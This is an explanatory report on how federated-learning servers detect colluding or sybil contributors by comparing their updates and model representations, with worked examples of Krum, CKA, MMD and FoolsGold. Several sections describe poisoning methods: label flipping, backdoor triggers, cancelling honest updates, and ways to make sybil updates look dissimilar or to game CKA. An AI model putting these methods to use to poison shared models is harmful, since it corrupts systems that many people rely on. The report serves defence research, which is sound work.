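# Detecting colluding contributors in distributed training by the similarity of their updates and representations

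## What is distributed training, and what can colluding contributors do to it?

In distributed training, several computers or organisations train one machine-learning model together. In a data centre, a single owner controls all the machines. In federated learning, the participants are separate parties, such as phone owners or hospitals, who keep their training data private and send in only the results of training on it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its basic algorithm at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) distinguish two settings in their survey of the field, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. In the "cross-device" setting, up to ten billion phones or other devices are available, and between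 50 and 5,000 take part at a time. In the "cross-silo" setting, there are 2 to 100 organisations, and most take part throughout.

Only the contributor (papers usually say "client" or "worker") sees its data, so nobody else can easily check its work. It can send whatever it likes, and several contributors can agree on what to send. Some defences look for such groups by comparing what contributors send, because a group working towards a hidden goal may produce results that are more alike than independent work would be. Whether to expect this depends a good deal on how the training works and who the colluders are.

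### One round of federated learning

Training proceeds in rounds. The server, the party that coordinates the training, picks some contributors and sends them the current weights of the shared model, $w_t$. Each contributor $k$ trains that model for a while on its own data and ends up with slightly different weights. The difference between the new weights and the old is its update, $\Delta_k$, a long vector with one entry for every weight in the model. The contributor sends the update back, and the server adds a weighted average of all the updates to the model:

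$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples that contributor $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total across all contributors in the round. If three contributors hold 100, 100 and 200 examples, their updates have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. Avent and colleagues estimate that a model for phones typically needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

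McMahan and colleagues call this federated averaging. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks generally doesn't give a working network. When they averaged two small digit-recognition networks, the result was far worse than either if the two had started from different random weights, but better than both if they had started from the same weights. Federated averaging gives every contributor the same starting weights in each round, which also makes it meaningful to compare two updates entry by entry.

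How much honest updates differ depends on how the data are distributed among contributors. The data are IID ("independent and identically distributed") if each contributor's examples are drawn at random from one common pool. Suppose $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error on contributor $k$'s examples and $f(w)$ is its average error on everyone's. With IID data, the expected value of $F_k(w)$ is $f(w)$, so each contributor has a small, noisy copy of the same problem, but with non-IID data $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of $f$.

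McMahan and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the IID version, they shuffled 60,000 images and gave 600 to each of 100 contributors. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, split them into 200 blocks and gave each contributor two blocks, so most contributors had images of only two digits. With the same settings, one network reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the IID data and after 229 rounds on the non-IID data.

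Real data differ between contributors in messier ways. Avent and colleagues give the examples of handwriting that slants differently from person to person, kangaroos that turn up only in Australia or in zoos, parked cars that are covered in snow only in some places, and users who would label the same sentence differently. Such non-IID data push honest updates apart, which makes a tight cluster of colluders easier to notice. But two honest hospitals with similar patients may also form a tight cluster.

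### Faults, sybils and colluders

Papers on attacks often group together three ideas that this report treats separately. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), for example, lists poisoned updates, fake identities and backdoors under the heading "Byzantine attacks".

"Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a component whose output can be anything at all. It needs no villain. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, give stalled processes and skewed samples of data as causes. They also proved that plain averaging cannot withstand even one Byzantine contributor, and the proof takes a line. Suppose there are $n$ contributors with equal weight, the honest ones send $V_1, \dots, V_{n-1}$, and the last one wants the average to come out as some vector $U$. It sends

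$$n\,U - (V_1 + \dots + V_{n-1}),$$

everybody else's work cancels, and the average is $U$. To do this exactly, the attacker has to know what the others sent. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, point out that near the end of training a good estimate will do, because updates then change little between rounds and the attacker can work from the previous one.

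A sybil is a false identity. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur described how one hostile party can present many identities to a peer-to-peer network and so control a large share of a system that relies on its members being separate. As a remedy, he discusses a trusted agency that certifies identities. He argues that without a central authority, sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

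Colluders in the strict sense are distinct parties with their own data who agree to work together. In *SoK*, a review of backdoor attacks by groups, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) distinguish the cross-device setting, where one adversary may control many hacked devices or sybils, from the cross-silo setting, where the threat is organisations that collude. An identity check stops sybils but not two real banks with a private agreement. Colluders also do not have to take part at the same time because, as Avent and colleagues note, contributors from an earlier round can coordinate with those in a later one.

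Colluders' updates don't have to resemble each other, either. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, instead of averaging them. Two colluders can defeat this rule. One sends a vector far from everyone else's, which shifts the mean of the whole set towards it, and the other sends a vector at that shifted mean, which the server then picks. The two updates may look nothing alike, and the attack works only because they differ.

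*XFED* (2026), a paper on attackers who do not coordinate, argues that collusion is impractical on a large scale. A successful attack typically requires control of about 20% of the contributors, and an adversary who breaks into that many machines risks detection, especially when the contributors are organisations. This argument is reasonable for break-ins, but it is weaker for organisations that collude willingly and does not apply to sybils where identities are free to create.

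### What the attackers want

Attackers can corrupt a model by altering their training data and then training as instructed (data poisoning), or by altering the update itself (model-update poisoning). Model-update poisoning is at least as powerful, because an attacker could directly send any update that poisoned data would produce.

In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants to make the model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this "availability poisoning" in its catalogue of attacks and notes that ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a small set of inputs, so the accuracy figures hardly change. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker labels real examples of one class as another and trains on them.

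A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model then recognises cars correctly, except green cars with the mark, which it labels "bird". The trigger can also be a natural property of the input, so that the model labels every green car "bird" without any added mark. The usual measure for both label flipping and backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs for which the final model gives the output the attacker wants.

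### Two sybils and the digit 1

A small experiment shows how little an attacker may need. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a one-layer classifier on MNIST with ten honest contributors, each holding all the examples of a single digit and no others. In each of 3,000 rounds, every contributor took one training step on 50 random images from its own data. The attacker's sybils held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

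| | No sybils | One sybil | Two sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s that the model takes for 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two sybils can make a model label 1s as 7s despite ten honest contributors, if only one of the ten has images of 1s. Every contributor counts equally, so with $s$ sybils, a share $s/(s+1)$ of the total weight behind images of 1s carries the label 7. With one sybil, that share is a half, and the model labels some 1s correctly and others as 7s. With two, it is two thirds, and the attack almost always succeeds because a classifier outputs whichever label scores higher. Accuracy on the other digits falls by less than two points, and someone monitoring only overall accuracy might attribute the drop to noise.

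The attack's success depends on how much honest weight supports the targeted class, so more honest contributors with other digits would not have helped. By the same arithmetic, if a hundred honest contributors each held an even mixture of digits, the 1s would carry the weight of ten contributors and the attacker would need more than ten sybils. The $n_k$ in the averaging formula is also a weakness, because a contributor can inflate its weight by generating more data or copying what it has, as Fung and colleagues note.

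Later work supports the idea that extra attackers mainly give an adversary more weight. Several research groups had reported that a backdoor becomes stronger when each attacker trains on only one piece of the trigger. Lian and colleagues noticed that these studies compared several attackers using a split trigger with one attacker using the whole trigger, which changed both the number of attackers and the trigger. They tested the two changes separately in 875 training runs on image classifiers. Adding attackers who all used the same whole trigger always raised the attack success rate, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In one set-up, where the attackers also scaled up their updates, a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the success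 rate of four attackers.

A handful of phones may do little damage to a large deployment. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that the research literature routinely assumed the adversary controlled up to a quarter of all contributors. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. When a more plausible 0.1% of contributors poisoned their data, accuracy under plain averaging fell only from 83.4% to 81.4% on a handwriting benchmark and from 86.6% to 85.1% on an image benchmark. These attacks were untargeted, so the attacker had to outweigh everyone, whereas an attacker who targets a rare class has to outweigh only the few contributors who hold examples of it.

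### Which sybils could a comparison catch?

The sybils in the MNIST experiment were among the easiest to detect, since they all trained on the same images with the same goal. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the 2020 version of the work by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, covers a wider range of sybils and classifies them by where their updates come from, how closely they coordinate, and whether they stay in the training process.

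| | Kind | What the sybils do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clones | Train on identical copies of one dataset |
| | Act-alikes | Train on different datasets |
| | Clowns | Make up updates without training on data |
| Coordination | Uncoordinated | Act without communicating |
| | Swarm | Synchronise loosely, from time to time |
| | Puppets | Synchronise in every round |
| Churn | Remainers | Join and stay |
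| | Churners | Join, leave and perhaps return |

A sybil has one label from each group. A similarity check is well suited to catching clones that don't coordinate and that remain to the end. FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues built, is aimed at clones that remain. Their updates still differ, because each clone draws its own random batch of images in each round. But when the server adds up a contributor's updates over many rounds, the random differences tend to cancel out, leaving the direction the clones have in common.

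Act-alikes share a goal but no data. In the backdoor experiment of Fung and colleagues, each sybil had its own random selection of digits, all with one white pixel in the corner and all labelled 7. A check may detect act-alikes to the extent that the shared goal affects their updates more than the differences in their data do. Colluders who are distinct parties are not sybils, but they resemble act-alikes more than any other kind of sybil. They are probably among the harder cases to detect, since much of what they send may be honest work on honest data.

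Clowns send made-up updates, so the adversary chooses how similar they are. The updates can be copies of each other or point in any direction that still serves the attack. Puppets can exploit this freedom fully. If one adds a random vector to its update and another subtracts the same vector, the average doesn't change but the two updates become less similar. A swarm can do some of this, less precisely. Churners deny the server a history, so it can use only the current round. Honest contributors in the cross-device setting also leave little history. Avent and colleagues expect a given phone to take part in training a model only once.

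Any such check also depends on assumptions about the server. The usual ones, which Fung and colleagues adopt, are that the server is honest and can read each contributor's update separately in every round, but cannot access anyone's training data. Fung and colleagues also assume that it has no clean test set for checking suspicious updates. Honesty is plausible, since the server's owner has no reason to ruin its own model. Access to separate updates is a stronger assumption, and it does not hold under secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the combined result. The adversary in this setting knows the shared model and can work out the average update, but cannot see any single honest contributor's update. For every class, at least one honest contributor must also hold true examples, because otherwise the model could never learn that class, however many sybils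 the server removed.

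## How is the similarity of two contributions measured?

A server that can read contributors' updates can compare them in two ways. It can treat the updates as lists of numbers and measure how far apart they are. Or it can add each update to a copy of the shared model, run the resulting models on the same inputs and compare their responses.

### Distance and angle

The usual measures for updates are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. For updates $a$ and $b$ with one entry per weight,

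$$\text{distance}(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-b_j)^2},\qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$. The cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a model has only two weights, and three contributors send $a=(3,4)$, $b=(6,8)$ and $c=(4,-3)$.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
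|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 5 | 1 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 7.1 | 0 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 11.2 | 0 |

The update $b$ is $a$ doubled. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a contributor can't hide its resemblance to another by scaling its update up or down. For the same reason, cosine can't detect an attacker who multiplies an update by 100 to overpower the average, so some defences also check length. Wang, Hu and Zou (2023), in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, list 24 defences that use length, Euclidean distance, cosine or some combination. They warn that very different vectors can get the same score, because one number sums up every weight. In the example, $b$ is at Euclidean distance 5 from $a$, and so is $(0,0)$, an update that changes nothing.

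The measured similarity can also depend on whether the server compares updates or whole models. The distance between two contributions is the same either way, because the shared starting weights cancel, but the cosine generally differs. If the round began from the weights $(100,100)$, then $a$ and $c$ produce the models $(103,104)$ and $(104,97)$, which have a cosine of 0.999 although the updates are at right angles.

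### How much similarity is coincidence?

Two random directions often nearly coincide in two dimensions, but almost never in a model with many weights. If we rotate the axes so that one update points along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector $v$ of length 1 is $v_1$, the first entry of $v$. The squares of the $d$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so $v_1^2$ is $1/d$ on average. A typical chance cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.001 for a million. With a million weights, even a cosine of 0.05 is 50 times the typical chance value.

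The more pairs a server compares, the higher the largest similarity it is likely to find by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses this problem for comparisons between the layers of two networks. The best of $M$ chance scores exceeds the average one by an amount that grows slowly, no faster than $\sqrt{\log M}$. A thousand contributors form 499,500 pairs, and the largest chance cosine among them would be around five times the typical one, or 0.005 for a million weights.

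The bigger difficulty is that honest updates can also be similar, because the contributors all start from the same weights and train for the same task. The cosine between two honest updates may be far above $1/\sqrt{d}$, the typical magnitude for two random directions in $d$ dimensions. A high cosine therefore shows that the updates have a common cause, but not that the cause is collusion.

### Same behaviour, different weights

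Two networks can have different weights and compute the same function. For example, a network with one hidden neuron can have the output $w_2\max(0,\,w_1x)$. The weights $(2,3)$ and $(4,1.5)$ both give $6x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise, but the distance between them is 2.5 and their cosine similarity is 0.81. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) rescale whole layers in the same way, multiplying one by a constant and dividing the next by it. They use this to prove that several published measures of a network's quality, all computed from weights alone, can take almost any value while the network's function stays the same.

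They also trained 100 digit classifiers and reset individual layers to their initial weights. Many of the networks stayed accurate when the reset layer was the third, fourth or fifth of six, so a large difference in weights may have little effect on accuracy.

In *FLARE*, a defence against poisoned updates, Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that two models with nearly the same weights can behave very differently. An attacker can exploit this by keeping a poisoned model's weights close to those of the honest models. Comparing the models' responses is meant to detect this.

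### Comparing how models respond

The server needs inputs to run the models on, usually a small clean dataset of its own. For each model, it records one layer's values in a matrix $X$, with a row for each of the $n$ inputs and a column for each neuron.

A **representational dissimilarity matrix** holds the distance between a model's responses to each pair of inputs. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) builds one for each contributor from its model's outputs, using one minus the cosine as the distance. The dissimilarity of two contributors is $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the entries above the diagonal in their two matrices. With 100 inputs, each matrix has 4,950 such entries, however many weights the model has.

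Suppose two models with two output neurons respond to three inputs as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Input 2 | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| Input 3 | (0, 5) | (−5, 0) |

Neuron by neuron, the models disagree. The first neuron gives 5, 4 and 0 in model A but 0, −3 and −5 in model B. However, B's responses are just A's turned by 90 degrees, and turning them doesn't change the angles between them. Both models have the same dissimilarity matrix:

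$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2&1\\0.2&0&0.4\\1&0.4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since different contributors' outputs may not line up. That makes sense in a hidden layer, because the next layer can undo a rotation. In the last layer of a classifier, though, each neuron stands for a class, so two models with the same matrix can make different predictions. Model A puts inputs 1 and 2 in the first class, while model B puts all three inputs in the second. Similarly, a digit classifier that swapped its outputs for 1 and 7 would have the same matrix as an honest one. The sybils in the MNIST experiment would change the matrix, however, because they labelled 1s as 7s but left the 7s alone, which pulls the responses to the two digits together.

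**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares similarities between inputs instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare neural networks. First subtract each neuron's mean from its column. The matrix $XX^\top$ then holds the dot product of every pair of responses in the first model, and $YY^\top$ holds the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, treated as long vectors. It also equals

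$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 for models A and B.

Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA, but rescaling individual neurons does. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because they proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change gives every model the same score when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and the responses to those inputs are linearly independent.

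CKA can be low even when two networks compute the same function. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons that vary independently and by equal amounts. If one neuron's output is multiplied by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10, the network still computes the same function, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is only about 0.2. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that some pairs of networks compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

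**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** measures whether two samples seem to come from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest gap between the averages of any function from a chosen class over the two distributions. They show how to compute it with a kernel $k$, a function that scores how close two points are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$$

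Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the first distribution, and $y$ and $y'$ from the second. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical points and almost 0 for distant ones. If one model's responses are all at one point and the other's are all at a point far away, the squared MMD is close to $1-0+1=2$. If both models' responses are all at the same point, it is $1-2+1=0$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues apply MMD to the next-to-last layer, with only ten inputs.

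The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has heavier tails, while a Gaussian kernel can, given enough data. MMD also ignores which input produced which response, so two models that differ only in swapping their responses to inputs 1 and 2 look identical. Unlike CKA, MMD is sensitive to rotation, so it works only if the neurons of the two models correspond, which the shared starting weights make likely.

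| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Updates | Which weights account for the difference |
| Cosine similarity | Updates | Length |
| Dissimilarity matrices, correlated | Relations between responses | Rotation; the length of each response, if the distance is based on cosine |
| Linear CKA | Relations between responses | Rotation; uniform scaling; a shift of all responses together |
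| MMD | Two sets of responses | Which input produced which response |

Every measure that compares responses can also miss a backdoor. The server doesn't know the backdoor's trigger, so the inputs it uses won't contain that trigger. The comparison can reveal the backdoor only if the backdoor changes the responses to ordinary inputs too.

### How reliable is CKA?

CKA can be high for models that have nothing in common. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two unrelated sets of random responses to $n = 200$ inputs, each with $d = 8{,}192$ neurons, and got a CKA of 0.976. This is again because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Each response has a dot product of about $d$ with itself and about $\sqrt{d}$ with any other. The diagonals therefore dominate both matrices of dot products, and the cosine between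 the matrices is roughly $d/(d+n)$, which is 0.976 here.

A corrected version, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonals, which lowered the score to 0.001. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that debiased CKA can range from −1 to 1. Gröger and colleagues offer a correction for any measure of this kind. They repeatedly shuffle the rows of one matrix so that responses no longer match inputs, recompute the score each time, and count only similarity above what the shuffled versions reach.

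Neither correction is enough to catch colluders. Both test whether two models are related at all, and the models of contributors to the same training run always are. Even separately built models can be very similar. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained language models, none derived from another, and found debiased scores between 0.61 and 0.80. When they gave the same architectures random weights, the average dropped from 0.69 to 0.46, so a good part of the similarity comes from training. One small model scored higher with an unrelated model (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). To interpret a score, the server would have to know what pairs of honest contributors typically score.

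CKA can also be low for models that are practically the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier's responses to 10,000 pictures and made a copy in which they moved all the responses for one class, in a direction that took none of them across the boundaries between classes. As they moved the class further, CKA between the original and the copy quickly fell to zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one of the 10,000 responses had the same effect but took a much larger shift.

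The opposite error may matter more for security. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which responses vary most, so changes in other directions barely affect it. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that removed some components of a model's representations. CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. CKA might likewise miss a backdoor that affects only directions with little variation.

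Finally, Davari and colleagues retrained an image classifier to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its original outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the chart of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a sword, with accuracy never below 85.3%.

These scores compare layers within one network, whereas a server compares the models of different contributors. The method should also work there, since colluders who can compute a score can train against it. Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, and they accept that many of the problematic changes may rarely occur in ordinary use. They urge caution especially when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, which is normally the case with a contributor's model.

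### Too alike or too different?

Some defences use similarity scores to flag contributors who are too alike, while others use the same scores to flag those who are too different from the rest.

Fung and colleagues argue that similar updates are suspicious because non-IID data keep honest contributors' updates apart, while a common objective makes sybils' updates similar. This approach doesn't require an honest majority, because each extra sybil adds more matching pairs. But honest contributors must differ from each other more than the colluders do. Zhang and colleagues object that the approach also misses a lone attacker, because no other contributor's update resembles the attacker's.

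Zhang and colleagues treat models that differ from the others as suspicious. In their experience, honest models form a dense cluster and poisoned ones lie scattered around it. They assume that more than half of the contributors are honest, as do Wang, Zhang and colleagues. This approach can catch a lone attacker, but it may also exclude an honest hospital with unusual patients.

An invented example shows how much depends on the data. Suppose there are seven honest contributors and three colluders, and their updates have the following cosine similarities.

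| | Varied honest data | Uniform honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest contributors | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two colluders | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| An honest contributor and a colluder | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Honest contributor's average with the other nine | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Colluder's average with the other nine | 0.37 | 0.49 |

When contributors' data varies, colluders can be detected because they are more similar to each other than honest contributors are. Removing the contributors with the lowest average similarity would remove honest ones and keep the colluders, whose similarity to each other raises their averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues decided against scoring contributors by their average MMD for this reason. When the data is uniform, the colluders do have the lowest average similarity, but a search for unusually similar pairs misses them because honest pairs are just as similar.

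The server has the scores but not the data, so it may be unable to tell which column applies. If colluders' updates are as similar to honest updates as honest updates are to each other, and no more similar to one another than that, neither approach will detect the colluders.

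## How does comparing model updates expose colluders?

A server that discards outliers may remove honest contributors and keep the colluders. How easily this happens depends on how the server identifies outliers.

### When honest contributors look like outliers

Two colluders can defeat a server that picks the update closest to all the others if one of them sends a faraway update. To prevent this, Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that scores each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbours. The server chooses $f$, the largest number of attackers it expects among the $n$ contributors, and gives update $\Delta_i$ the score

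$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it. Faraway updates drop out of the honest contributors' scores, since each honest contributor has at least $n-f-1$ honest neighbours to fill the sum. Krum changes the model by the one update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum throws away less honest work by removing the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averaging the rest.

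Multi-Krum gives an update a low score if it has close neighbours, and colluders can be each other's neighbours. For example, ten honest contributors with very different data might send updates of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that the squared distance between any two is 2. Sybils might send slightly longer updates, at a squared distance of 3 from every honest one but only 0.1 from each other. Multi-Krum then fails once there are four sybils, even if the server sets $f$ to their exact number.

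| Sybils | Score of an honest update | Score of a sybil's update | Multi-Krum removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 24 | The sybil |
| 3 | 16 | 18.2 | The three sybils |
| 4 | 16 | 15.3 | Four honest contributors |
| 5 | 16 | 12.4 | Five honest contributors |

Each score is a sum of eight squared distances. Each extra sybil replaces a squared distance of 3 with one of 0.1 in the other sybils' sums, while honest contributors' scores stay the same.

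Fung and colleagues saw much the same in practice when they repeated their attack on the digit 1, in which each of ten honest contributors held data for a single digit. They gave Multi-Krum the true number of sybils. Multi-Krum worked until about a third of the contributors were sybils and failed beyond that. They explain that it removes honest contributors when honest updates vary more than the sybils' updates do.

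They also describe a third as Multi-Krum's theoretical limit, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives the limit as $f<(n-2)/2$, or just under half, and raises it to $n/2$ with a small change to the rule. The four sybils among fourteen contributors in the example are well within either limit. The trouble is that such guarantees become weak when honest updates vary a lot. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves one for a slightly adapted Krum: the squared distance from the chosen update to the honest average is at most

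$$6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that same average. With ten honest contributors and five sybils, the factor is 12. In the example, this allows a squared distance of up to 10.8, although the honest average itself has a squared length of only 0.1. A sybil's update, at a squared distance of 2.1, easily satisfies the guarantee.

Multi-Krum also depends on a good guess for $f$, even when honest contributors have similar data. In another experiment by Fung and colleagues, ten honest contributors each had a uniform sample of MNIST, and five sybils tried to keep training from finishing. Multi-Krum stopped them when $f$ was larger than the number of sybils, but not when $f$ was 2.

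The trimmed mean works on one model weight at a time. The server drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values that contributors sent for that weight, then averages the rest. Suppose a weight helps the model recognise 1s. The only honest contributor with images of 1s sends +1, the other nine honest contributors send 0, and two sybils send −1. Trimming one value from each end removes the +1 and one of the −1s. The remaining values average −0.1, slightly worse than the untrimmed average of −0.08. Trimming two from each end gives 0, as does taking the median, which removes the sybils' influence but also that of the only honest contributor with images of 1s.

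Fung and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean (with 10% and 20% trimming) against up to nine sybils, using both label-flipping and backdoor attacks. They found that neither was an adequate defense against many sybils, and concluded that no summary statistic can be, because a large enough group of sybils controls it.

### FoolsGold, step by step

Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, reduces the influence of contributors whose updates are too similar, without needing an estimate of the number of attackers. In each round, the server computes a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 for every contributor and multiplies that contributor's update by it.

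1. The server adds up all the updates that contributor $i$ has sent so far, $H_i=\sum_t\Delta_{i,t}$.
2. It rates how important each of the model's weights is to the output.
3. For every pair of contributors, it computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between $H_i$ and $H_j$, in which important weights count for more. It also records each contributor's highest similarity to anyone else, $v_i=\max_{j\neq i}c_{ij}$.
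4. If $v_j>v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This is the "pardoning" step.
5. It sets $\alpha_i=1-\max_{j\neq i}c_{ij}$, using the pardoned similarities, and divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one.
6. It replaces each $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$, where $\kappa$ is a setting, and rounds anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above 1 down to 1.

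Summing updates over rounds, as in step 1, can make sybils' updates look much more similar. Suppose each sybil's update is a common vector plus random noise three times as long, and the noise is independent between sybils and between rounds. The cosine between two sybils' updates in one round is then about $1/(1+9)=0.1$. After $T$ rounds, the common part of the sum is $T$ times as long but the noise is only about $\sqrt{T}$ times as long, so the cosine rises to about $T/(T+9)$, which is 0.92 after 100 rounds. Summing also brings out whatever direction honest contributors have in common.

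Step 2 is needed because many weights affect neither the task nor the attack. In MNIST, for instance, the corners of the images are nearly always black, so sybils could put arbitrary values in the corresponding weights to make their updates look different. FoolsGold measures importance by the size of the weights in the model's output layer. The server can use only the largest weights ("hard" filtering) or count each in proportion to its size ("soft" weighting). In deep networks, FoolsGold compares only the output layer, because Fung and colleagues found it harder to reason about how weights in earlier layers affect the output.

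In step 3, the server uses the highest similarity rather than the average, so one close match is enough to expose a sybil no matter how many honest contributors there are.

Pardoning protects honest contributors who happen to resemble a sybil. The printed algorithms in both the 2018 preprint and the 2020 paper give the condition as $v_j>v_i$, where $v$ is a contributor's highest similarity to any other contributor, so the reduction benefits whichever of the two has the lower $v$. A sybil usually resembles another sybil even more closely, so it gets no reduction when compared with an honest contributor.

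The steps work out as follows for two sybils whose updates have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.1 to those of one honest contributor, with $\kappa=1$.

| | Honest contributor | Each sybil |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity, $v_i$ | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Highest similarity after pardoning | 0.011 | 0.95 |
| One minus that | 0.989 | 0.05 |
| After division by the largest | 1 | 0.051 |
| After the logarithm and rounding | 1 | 0 |

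The pardoned value for the honest contributor is $0.1\times0.1/0.95=0.011$. In the last step, the server raises the sybils' value from −2.43 to 0 and lowers the honest contributor's from infinity to 1, so the sybils no longer influence the model.

Pardoning didn't change the outcome here, but it can in other cases. Suppose a second honest contributor has a cosine of 0.7 to both sybils, perhaps because it holds data from the class they are attacking, and 0.1 to the first honest contributor. Without pardoning, its $\alpha$ would be 0.3 before the division and 0 at the end, the same final value as the sybils'. Pardoning reduces its highest similarity to $0.7\times0.7/0.95=0.52$, which gives it a final $\alpha$ of 0.46. It still loses just over half its influence, but its updates can partly counter the attack on that class.

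With $\kappa=1$, the last step turns any value below 0.38 into 0 and any value above 0.62 into 1. The division in step 5 always leaves at least one contributor with full influence. If all contributors have the same highest similarity, they all keep full influence, however high that similarity is. This is right if everyone is honest but wrong if some are sybils.

### How well does FoolsGold work?

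Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four datasets, with one honest contributor for each class.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Examples | Honest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10 |
| VGGFace2 | Faces | 7,380 | 10 |
| KDDCup | Network traffic, normal or hostile | 494,020 | 23 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 1,500 | 50 |

The models were one-layer classifiers, except for the two deep networks used on the face data, which had 727,000 and 128 million weights. Each result is an average of five runs. The main tests used neither update histories nor importance ratings, so FoolsGold compared only the updates from the current round.

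FoolsGold stopped most attacks with little loss of accuracy. Attacks failed when five sybils shared one target and when five groups of five sybils each had a different target. In the most extreme test, 990 sybils failed to make an MNIST model label 1s as 7s against ten honest contributors. When Fung and colleagues increased the number of sybils from one to nine, FoolsGold stopped all the larger groups, but Multi-Krum did not.

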